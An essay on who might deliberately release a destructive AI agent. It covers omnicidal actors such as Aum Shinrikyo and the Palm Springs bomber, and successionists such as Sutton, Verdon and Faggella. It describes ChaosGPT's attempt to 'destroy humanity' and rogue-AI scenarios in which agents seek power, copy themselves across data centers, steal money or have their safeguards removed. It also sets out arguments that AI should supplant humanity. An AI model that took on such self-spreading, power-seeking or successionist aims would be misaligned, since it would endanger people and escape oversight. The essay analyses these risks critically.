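# Who might want to release a destructive AI agent: omnicidal actors and AI successionism

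## Whom the risk literature names, and why

Deliberate release means intentionally setting an AI agent to work outside anyone's control, either giving it a harmful goal or knowing that it may do great harm. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running searches, writing and executing code or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns unintended loss of control, in which a company builds a system whose goals differ from the ones it intended and the system escapes its control. Deliberate release can happen without such a mistake, because it only takes a person willing to do it.

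Writers on the subject name two kinds of people. The first want omnicide, which Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to mean the killing of all or almost all human beings. An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants this and would bring it about if able, whether or not they care what comes afterwards. Someone who wants to kill a great many people, but not almost everyone, does not fit the definition. The second kind believe in AI successionism, the view that AI should, or may acceptably, take over from humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. Successionists do not necessarily want anyone to die. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

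Deliberate release is harder to separate from accident than the definition suggests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three ways of losing control of AI: structurally, as society hands more and more decisions to automated systems; intentionally, when someone unleashes an AI to do harm; and by accident, when automated AI research outruns its safeguards. A laboratory that publishes a dangerous model sincerely believing it is safe has made an error, but someone who publishes it thinking it may well be catastrophic has released it deliberately, whatever they hoped for. A deliberate attack can also cause an existential catastrophe by mistake if an attacker with limited aims misjudges the weapon, as the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) points out in *Agential Risks*. This seems especially likely with an uncontrolled AI agent, since nobody can call it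 back once it has done the harm the attacker intended.

The stock example of a deliberate release is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks in a loop, told it to "destroy humanity", "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality", and set it to run until it had finished. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), the agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and tried unsuccessfully to get a second AI agent to help with the research. Its only effect on the world at that point was two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) attributes the failure to ChaosGPT's inability to make workable long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.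 The paper also implies that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-4, then the newest model, but The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it ran on the older GPT-3.5.

Agents are far more capable now. The best can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment, according to November 2026 measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), as reported by Faisal (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

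### The argument that someone will do it

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) still offer the most complete short argument for worrying about deliberate release. Its three steps are not equally strong.

When many people have access to a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them determines the outcome for everyone. This can happen without malice. In one example from the risk literature, several research teams could publish an AI model with biological skills. Most judge it too risky, but one disagrees and publishes it, so the others' restraint makes no difference.

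If *N* people could each release a dangerous agent, and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so in a given decade, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives a similar example for accidents: if 500 people have a doomsday button and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, destruction within the decade is about 99 percent likely. If *p* were one in 100,000, the same 500 people would produce a risk of about half a percent, but with a million people disaster would again be close to certain. One person is enough to cause the disaster, but estimating the danger requires both *N* and *p*, and *p* is much harder to find.

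Hendrycks and colleagues hold that merely releasing a capable AI could cause mass destruction, even if no one orders it to do harm. The reasoning comes from the wider literature on AI control, and *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes it. An agent pursuing almost any large goal does better with more computing power and fewer obstacles, so it may adopt these as subgoals, and people may be among the obstacles. In one of Bengio's examples, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus that decimates the human population.

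If AI systems drift towards harm by themselves, anyone who wants a powerful AI to operate without human control is dangerous, whatever their reason, and a successionist who wishes no one harm is as dangerous as a mass murderer. If released agents instead mostly follow their instructions, or achieve little, as ChaosGPT did, then only people with destructive goals matter, and they are a much smaller group.

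Hendrycks and colleagues list many groups that might want to release a destructive AI agent. They begin with accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on its development or spread, and they quote Larry Page, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, all prominent in the field, on AI as humanity's successor. They also name psychopaths and sociopaths (around 3 percent of the population, by the figure they cite), people who have lost their livelihoods to automation and want to retaliate, and the sort of person who commits a mass shooting or bombing with no earlier history of violence. The last group is well-intentioned people who grow attached to AI companions and demand rights or autonomy for them.

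This is a reasonable list of people to consider, but it is weak evidence that any of them would release a destructive agent, because nearly every entry infers that willingness from a belief or motive that doesn't imply it. Someone can want AI developed quickly and also want it to stay under its owners' control. Someone can think succession is inevitable, or even welcome it, without planning to bring it about. A person who thinks chatbots deserve rights can campaign for a law. The resentful worker and the mass shooter do at least have a motive for harming people, but wanting to harm an employer or a crowd is very different from wanting to harm everyone.

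Bengio gives a better reason for taking the malicious cases seriously. Anger, hatred, cults, sociopathy and psychotic episodes already cause violence, but the damage is limited because such conditions are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI would provide the means, leaving the rarity of these conditions as the only protection.

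*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, keeps the 2023 text's claim that a single individual could cause a loss of control. It still mentions ChaosGPT, but now describes it as "impotent". It also keeps, in a weaker form, the idea that harmful orders are unnecessary, since the worrying instruction is now to "survive and spread", which does not mention killing. The passage on unleashed agents no longer lists motives and instead describes methods. An agent could steal money as North Korea's hackers do, copy itself across data centers, and eventually use hacked robots to spread bioweapons. That change is sensible for a paper addressed to national security officials, but it adds nothing to what the 2023 text said about who would release such an agent.

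### Other lists of suspects

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, had drawn up a longer list seven years before. They asked who might build a malevolent AI on purpose and came up with eleven kinds of actor:

- militaries, governments, corporations and would-be world rulers, all after dominance of one sort or another;
- black-hat hackers and ordinary criminals;
- doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", and psychopaths who want a place in the history books;
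- people who deny that AI is risky and set out to prove it, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

Of the actors on this list, only the doomsday cults want the world to end, and none welcomes AI as humanity's successor. The actors seeking dominance need an AI that obeys them and people left to dominate, so releasing an AI they don't control would defeat their purpose. The risk deniers would not be releasing a destructive AI deliberately, because they do not believe their system could do great harm.

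Torres tried to be more systematic, starting from what Torres calls the agent-tool coupling, the idea that a technology endangers the world only when joined to someone who would use it, on purpose or by mistake. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In the safer one, nearly everybody has access to world-destroying weapons, but the inhabitants are peaceful. The more dangerous one has a single such weapon, within reach of a quarter of the population, but the inhabitants are psychopaths.

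The next step is to ask who would press a doomsday button if one existed. Most terrorists would not. The Irish Republican Army could hardly have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and states want to go on existing. Torres concludes that a person who aims at extinction must meet two conditions: they must not value their own survival, and they must want every other human being to die. Across the two 2016 articles, four human types come out as candidates:

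- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved;
- ecological extremists, who think that the biosphere can recover only without people;
- negative utilitarians, who want to end suffering;
- "idiosyncratic" actors, such as school shooters, whose hatred might widen from their classmates to everyone.

Torres suspects that the idiosyncratic type has the most potential members.

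AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. Torres counts superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as an agent rather than a tool, and mentions only briefly that a programmer who deliberately made one hostile would also be a dangerous agent. The two-part test also misses successionists, because it covers only people who desire death. Successionists may value their own lives and wish nobody dead, yet be willing to accept extinction for the sake of something they consider better.

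Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, treats goals as largely separate from motives and lists four goals: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilization, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. People with the same motive can have different goals. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out, while another radical environmentalist might want human extinction. Goals affect the choice of weapon, since an uncontrollable AI agent suits someone who wants everyone dead much better than someone who wants people to survive without industry.

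Critch and Tsimerman divide omnicide into five categories that are exhaustive by construction: omnicide that nobody intends, and omnicide intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. They define intention broadly. If a government means to kill only its enemies and nearly everyone dies, they count the result as intentional omnicide, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. The state category can therefore include governments that are not omnicidal actors. If a successionist freed an AI without wanting anyone killed and the AI then killed everyone, the case would be classified under AI systems, and the classification would not show the successionist's role.

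Critch and Tsimerman give four motives for individuals: punishing humanity for unforgivable wrongs, giving AI a "fresh start" free of human flaws, ending human suffering, and feeling power over others. Someone with the "fresh start" motive would be both omnicidal and successionist. But the motives appear in a fictional story, whose premise is that people rehearse atrocities in simulated worlds until the wish to destroy humanity becomes common. The one real group mentioned there, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, would be unlikely to release a destructive AI agent because, as Torres notes, it rejects violence and coercion.

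### The world-exploder

The wish to end suffering is on both Torres's list and Critch and Tsimerman's, and it entered the literature as an objection to a moral theory. Strong negative utilitarianism holds that the only moral requirement is to minimize suffering, and that happiness does not count. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, asked what a ruler should do who had a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and under the theory the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart called this figure the "benevolent world-exploder" and argued that the theory must be wrong, taking it for granted that the act would be wicked.

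In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has the same problem. It would also approve of killing everybody and replacing them with happier beings, such as sentient machines, if that increased total well-being. This reasoning could lead an ordinary utilitarian to something very like violent successionism. Utilitarians often respond to smaller cases of this kind by saying that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life, and they could say the same here.

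Torres infers from Smart's objection that negative utilitarians could become a threat to human survival as powerful weapons spread. That is a large step, because Smart showed only what a principle implies, and people who hold a principle routinely decline to act on its strangest consequences or deny that it has them.

All the typologies can show that a motive is conceivable, in that a person could hold it without being confused and releasing an AI agent would serve it. But classifying motives can't establish whether anyone holds them, or how many people do. Pistono and Yampolskiy say that the prevalence of such attempts is the important thing, yet they give eleven categories and no numbers. Bengio handles this more carefully in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He separates the claim that "someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI" to do something catastrophic from the question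 of whether anyone can build the system, and asks experts to estimate the claim's probability. In 2016, Torres looked for a notable group that wanted both to die and to kill everyone else, and found none.

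## People and groups that have sought mass death

Writers on AI risk tend to cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, as a real group that tried to destroy the world. Hendrycks and colleagues say its motive was to bring about the end of the world. That fairly describes some of what the cult preached and an order its leader gave in 1990, but it doesn't describe the subway attack well.

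### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, started Aum as a yoga school in the mid-1980s. The Tokyo District Court sentenced him to death in 2004 and described how his teaching had changed in its judgment, which is available from the Courts of Japan. In 1987 he said that Aum could prevent a nuclear war by spreading its teaching worldwide. By 1989 he held that Armageddon was unavoidable, but that Aum might limit the deaths to a quarter of humanity. In November 1992 he told university audiences that nine out of ten people in the developed countries would die in the coming wars, and hinted that the way to survive was to join Aum and train under him.

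Asahara also taught that if someone was building up enough bad karma to go to hell, an enlightened person could kill them and send them to a higher world, which would benefit both killer and victim. He called this *poa*. Aum first murdered individuals who threatened it. In 1989 his followers strangled a member who wanted to leave, and later that year they killed a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son.

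In February 1990 Asahara and 24 of his followers stood for the Japanese parliament, and all lost badly. About two months later he called some twenty leading members to his room, told them that gentler methods could no longer save people, and ordered them to spread botulinum bacteria, which produce a deadly toxin, across the world. According to the court, he compared the plan to a medieval plague that he said had cut Europe's population to a third or a quarter. He said that the killing was properly work for the gods, but that Aum had to do it because the gods would not be able to spare the right people, and he wanted "Aum's children" left alive.

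The cult Aum Shinrikyo had unusual resources for a group that sought mass death. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, and news reports collected in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* add another 30,000 in Russia. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. A 1995 US Senate staff report, available from the Federation of American Scientists, lists a physicist, an organic chemist, a heart specialist and a former researcher at Japan's space agency among the members. The head of the biological weapons program had done doctoral research in virology.

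None of this produced a working biological weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) is the best account of the program. The study was led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. According to a summary by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, members drove trucks around the Tokyo area in the spring of 1990, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. They may have made 450 metric tons of the liquid. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned.

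In the summer of 1993 Aum tried again with anthrax, first from the roof of a cult building in a residential part of Tokyo and then from a truck. Asahara directed one of these attacks in person. Neighbors complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never had a harmful strain of either bacterium.

Aum Shinrikyo did kill people with sarin. On June 27, 1994, members released it in a residential district of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140. On March 20, 1995, they released it on three Tokyo subway lines, killing 13 and injuring more than 5,800. These figures come from *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice. Reports from the time of the trials give seven deaths in Matsumoto and twelve in Tokyo.

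### What the subway attack was for

Both sarin attacks had an immediate, practical purpose. WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara* reports that in Matsumoto, Asahara wanted to murder a judge who was hearing a civil suit involving the cult, although he meant to kill other residents too. The subway attack was a response to an expected police raid. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Asahara learned on March 18, 1995 that a raid on the cult was likely, and ordered his followers to prepare sarin the same day. The three subway lines attacked all stop at Kasumigaseki, where the government ministries and the National Police Agency are located. The court found that the plotters expected the attack to thwart the raids, but the police searched Aum's buildings two days later.

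The raid may explain only the date and target of the attack. According to the Ministry of Justice, Aum worked on a large sarin plant between November 1993 and December 1994, well before the raid, and intended to use it to kill an unspecified number of people. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) treats the cult's attacks as attempts to set off an apocalyptic war from which Asahara would emerge as a new Christ.

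But even on that reading, Aum does not fit the definition of an omnicidal actor very well. Asahara wanted some people to survive, and he wanted to rule them. One of his 1989 books claims that the god Shiva wished Aum's kind of believer to rule the nations. The 1990 order comes closest to fitting the definition, but whether it does depends on how many people he meant to spare. He also did not pursue mass killing steadily. The court found that from about August 1991 until the autumn of 1992 he did not talk about such plans, and instead toured Buddhist sites abroad, appeared on television and recruited. Bleek knows of no outside event that made him start again, and attributes it to his whims.

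Not all of the group's 10,000 members wanted the world to end. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes, and the ordinary members who staffed the weapons facilities often did not know what they were helping to make.

### Whether an AI agent would have helped Aum

Aum failed with biological weapons despite having money, scientists, buildings and several years. Danzig, quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), attributes this to the need for "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas someone with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. Bleek thinks the biological program had so many weaknesses that fixing just one would not have saved it.

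Aum's failure is only partly reassuring, because much of it was due to bungling. Bleek describes a group with short attention spans and little patience for technical problems, and warns that another group might be less inept. Aum also kept trying for five years after its first failure, and stopped only when the police arrested its leaders.

An AI assistant might have given a group like Aum the expert knowledge and patience it lacked, and pointed out its worst mistakes. It could not have done the laboratory work, and inexperience in the lab was a large part of the group's problem, though good step-by-step advice might have made up for some of that.

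The other possibility is that the agent is itself the weapon, as in a deliberate release. The attacker then doesn't need a laboratory, but does need a model far more capable than the one behind ChaosGPT, the computers to run it on, and some way around its safeguards. Aum's experience with bacteria is very little help in judging how hard any of that would be. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue more generally that terrorists will struggle to get superintelligence if building it takes a huge data center, unless a radicalized computer scientist already works there.

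Aum's history suggests that a group like it would have no reason to deliberately release an AI agent. Asahara said he would not leave the killing to the gods because they could not pick out the people he wanted to keep. An AI agent outside anyone's control has the same drawback, so a group with his aims ought to prefer an AI that obeys it.

That assumes the group judges the technology correctly. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that someone seeking world domination might release a superintelligence because they wrongly believed it shared their ideology. Aum's members, who searched Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes, could plausibly have made the same mistake.

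### The Palm Springs bombing

Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, came closer to wanting everyone dead but had far fewer resources. On May 17, 2025, he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and gutted the clinic, but damaged no embryos.

Bartkus's writings expressed a belief that the world should not be populated, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The FBI described them as nihilistic and anti-natalist, according to ASIS International's *Fertility clinic attack*. Anti-natalists think that people should not have children. Bartkus's reason was that every new person is exposed to suffering and death. If everyone stopped having children, humanity would die out, so his position looks like a form of pro-extinctionism, the view that it would be good, or better on balance, if humanity ceased to exist. Most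 people who hold such a view do not act on it violently. Bartkus did, but his target was a clinic that helps people have children, and bombing it could not have brought extinction any nearer. We can only guess whether he would have killed everyone if he had been able to.

Investigators also said that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives, which is very different from releasing an AI agent. He allegedly got more substantial help from Daniel Park, of Washington State. Federal authorities arrested Park in June 2025 and accused him of supplying chemicals for the bomb and traveling to California to experiment with them in Bartkus's garage. The two had met in fringe online forums through their shared opposition to procreation (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). CBS News (2025)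 reported that the FBI had not been aware of Bartkus before the attack.

The head of the FBI's Los Angeles office said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". The bureau also has a separate formal category, "nihilistic violent extremism", for people who commit crimes mainly because they hate society and want it to collapse. Someone can have nihilistic ideas, enjoy the thought of chaos, or want society to collapse without wanting everybody dead, so the number of FBI cases in this category doesn't show how many omnicidal actors there are.

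### Other people who have wished for extinction

Torres's "idiosyncratic" type includes school shooters. Eric Harris, one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that mankind should be killed and that no one should survive. He then killed people at his school and himself. His case shows that a person can wish for everyone's death and also be ready to murder, though guns limited how many people he could kill.

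Kallenborn and Ackerman collect several examples from the radical fringe of environmentalism, and these vary a good deal in how seriously one should take them:

- RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. This is Aum's pattern again, with chosen survivors.
- A notice in the *Earth First! Journal* in 1989 asked for research on a virus that would eliminate the human species and no other.
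- The Gaia Liberation Front called humanity a "virus" and a "cancer" and argued for removing it from the planet. Its statement of purpose carries the subtitle "A Modest Proposal", which is the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies, so at least part of it may be a joke.
- Pentti Linkola, a Finnish activist, said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button "if it meant millions of people would die". Millions of people are a tiny fraction of humanity, so the remark is a wish for mass murder and not for omnicide.

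Kallenborn and Ackerman think three ideologies could lead a group to what they call existential terrorism, meaning an attempt to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization worldwide. The first is extreme environmentalism. The second is "cathartic utopianism", the outlook of Torres's apocalyptic terrorists, and this is where they put Aum. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the theory behind Smart's world-exploder, though they know of no violent group that has adopted it as its platform. Torres adds that a negative utilitarian would want a weapon with a high chance of killing everyone, because a partial catastrophe would leave many people alive and suffering more. An AI agent of doubtful ability would therefore be a bad choice for such a person.

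Terrorists with ordinary political aims need people to stay alive, as Torres argued of the Irish Republican Army. They also usually want to send a message, which requires survivors to receive it. So although terrorism is common, we can't use most of it to estimate how many people would want to end the world.

Kallenborn and Ackerman are much less reassuring about individuals. With roughly eight billion people alive, they think a few are almost certain to see wiping out humanity as the solution to their troubles. This is plausible, and the cases of Harris and Bartkus make it more so, but we cannot estimate from it how many such people there are. Collecting more cases would not solve this, because we hear about the people who attacked somebody or published a manifesto and have no idea how many others had the same thoughts and did nothing. None of the attackers described here used an AI agent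 as a weapon, and the person who gave ChaosGPT its orders had an agent that could hardly do anything.

In Kallenborn and Ackerman's view, we have been protected from these individuals because one person can rarely do existential harm alone. It takes a group, and its members generally have to share the motive. An ideology can spread to a dozen competent colleagues in a way that extreme depression or a private delusion can't, but few ideologies call for everyone to die.

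The need for skilled, loyal followers seems to be the protection that capable AI agents would weaken most. Asahara needed chemists, doctors and drivers who would obey him, and he had members killed when he thought they might talk. A person with an agent that could do those followers' work would not have to convert anyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged existential terrorism extremely unlikely overall "at least in the near to medium term", but they were writing in 2023 and named AI as one of the technologies that could considerably lower the barriers.

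### Causing extinction indirectly

An attacker could also get someone else to cause the destruction. Kallenborn and Ackerman's main example is nuclear war. Terrorists are very unlikely to acquire enough warheads to threaten humanity, but they might fool an early-warning system into reporting an attack, or stage an atrocity and plant evidence that a rival nuclear state was responsible. This would take less equipment than building a weapon but much more luck, because political and military leaders would have to respond exactly as the attacker hoped.

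Governments could also cause a catastrophe by overreacting to terrorism. In one of the paper's scenarios, a state strips the safeguards from a superintelligent AI so it can deploy it sooner to hunt down a terrorist group, then loses control of it. This could happen even if the terrorists never wanted such an outcome.

Finally, someone could sabotage the measures that protect humanity from an existing danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this an existential spoiler. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a saboteur inside the space agency could kill everyone without directly harming anyone. Such sabotage works only if the danger is real and close, and if nobody can repair the damage in time. But it takes comparatively little skill, and the saboteur need not want extinction. Radical environmentalists might wreck a geoengineering project because they object to geoengineering. Another of the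 paper's examples is removing the safeguards around a superintelligent AI, which someone might do out of sympathy for the AI, without wanting anyone to die.

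## People who welcome AI replacing humanity

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent scientist to welcome AI succession. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

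1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or AI-augmented humans. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the first and last are weaker than they look. The most intelligent people do not run most countries, so the fourth step only works if the gap between AIs and humans matters much more than the gaps among humans, which it may. The first step describes politics as it stands now, and Sutton argues for keeping it that way. In a June 2025 lecture he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to NUS News'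 *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). His examples include calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power, all of which he attributes to fear (The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*). If succession were certain regardless, he would hardly need to oppose these measures. His argument works better as a forecast of what will happen if nobody coordinates.

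Sutton also thinks that "we should not resist succession", a remark quoted in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary hostile to such views. He made the same point on a 2023 panel, which Rifat summarizes in *What is the future of AI alignment?* But even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we shouldn't resist it. Death is inevitable, and people still go to the doctor because it matters when and how they die. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, which is a reason to resist the bad versions. According to Rifat, the 2023 panel also agreed that individual decisions can be consequential however inevitable progress appears.

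The conclusion rests on separate views about what is valuable. Sutton asks people to take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they build and can change it much faster. He thinks we should be proud of starting this stage, and that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

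Patel replied that kinship is little reason to hand over the future, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand it to them. Sutton said he is open to change because he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. He would like to give AIs good values, much as parents do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but said it was very important that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

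That is hard to reconcile with what Sutton has said about extinction. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species die out eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." That is a large condition, but people wiped out by AIs would not have agreed to it. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* covers the same essay, but its headline goes well beyond Sutton's words, since he spoke openly and did not say he hoped for extinction.

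Sutton proposes decentralized cooperation. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) compares the politics of AI to the politics of people and rejects centralized control in both. In the talk's abstract, he calls for people to greet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". On the 2023 panel he suggested treating some advanced AIs as citizens rather than tools, though he excluded systems such as self-driving cars. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so people and AIs could too. But people manage it partly because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else, and Sutton predicts in his fourth step that this will change. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, also on the panel, said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This isn't very comforting, because humans have driven many less intelligent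 species extinct, usually without meaning to.

### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement begun in 2022 to speed up AI. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, bases it on thermodynamics. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes his claims that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that futures in which it does so are much more likely. Verdon wants e/acc to speed up this process. He thinks more intelligence is better, whoever or whatever has it, because intelligence helps to capture energy. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he says e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he doesn't mind whether intelligence runs on living cells or on chips.

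Even if the physics is right, it isn't a reason to want more intelligence in the universe, just as gravity isn't a reason to jump. And if physical laws make the growth of intelligence as likely as Verdon thinks, it is unclear why a movement is needed to promote it.

Many people who like e/acc do not share his indifference to biology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* he wrote that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", which is close to the opposite of succession. Vox also counts Garry Tan and Sam Altman as supporters. Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile, and OpenAI's Altman told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me". Neither statement is about replacing humans.

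The other route starts from compassion and is a version of Knutsson's point about replacing everybody with happier beings. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of wellbeing, gives no special weight to humans. Suppose a fixed amount of resources is divided between humans and AIs, and each unit always produces more wellbeing if AIs use it. Total wellbeing is then highest when humans get nothing.

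Philosophers have long used this kind of case, called a "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* renames the monster a "super-beneficiary" and describes a compromise in which AIs get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest, AI Frontiers reports. On the formula above, the compromise gives up less than a hundredth of a percent of the highest possible total, so a utilitarian with even slight doubts about the theory has good reason to accept it. AI Frontiers does not treat this as reassuring, because it expects utilitarians to choose the AIs if they could not have both.

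The argument holds only if AIs are conscious and get more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. An AI could be extremely capable and meet neither condition.

### Faggella, Page and Musk

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to build what he calls a worthy successor, an AI so capable and valuable that people would want it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether it was the best carrier. He suggested that if AI could spread the flame much further, we should let it.

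Vox's reporter attended on condition of naming only the keynote speakers. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. A biologist preferred merging humans with AI. He wanted to ask an AI to work out how best to do this and then "take it off the leash", and he expected only a select group of people to make it through.

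Vox takes this as evidence that successionism is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that people at important companies are interested, but attending the symposium doesn't mean they agree with successionism. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, went there to say that AI should remain a tool.

The evidence about Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is better known but much less direct. Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk tells this story himself, most recently in a December 2026 interview that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He says there that the disagreement led him to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, so he is not a neutral witness. The physicist Max Tegmark gives a second account in his book *Life 3.0*, which describes Page arguing that digital life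 is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The two accounts make it likely that Page argued for something like this, but they are other people's recollections of conversations, and people often overstate their views when arguing at a party.

Musk's position has varied. In August 2014 he wrote: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Arena's *The Silicon Man* compares this with a post from April 2025 in which Musk repeated the prediction without the regret. A critic writing in *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* read the 2025 post as nearly saying that humanity exists to produce an AI that will supplant it, although Musk had described only what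 seemed to be happening.

In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk recast the old warning as a possible success, in which humanity helps superintelligence spread beyond Earth, though he still warned about AI's dangers. This sounds much more like successionism. But in the December interview he said that people should stay on humanity's side even if humans turn out to be a boot loader, and that he would ideally like a superintelligent AI to protect people.

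### Objections and replies

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), is open to AIs replacing humanity, depending on what the AIs are like. He can imagine being content with AIs that explore the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and remember humans fondly, but not with an unconscious AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. If consciousness accompanies only a few kinds of information processing, the successors might lack it, and then perhaps nothing of value would be left. Alexander would also want the AIs to be separate individuals and to be curious about some things for their own sake.

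A system can capture energy very efficiently without having any experiences, which is a serious problem for Verdon's version of successionism. It is less of a problem for Faggella's, since consciousness is part of what he wants to pass on. But he would need to tell whether an AI was conscious before handing anything over, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

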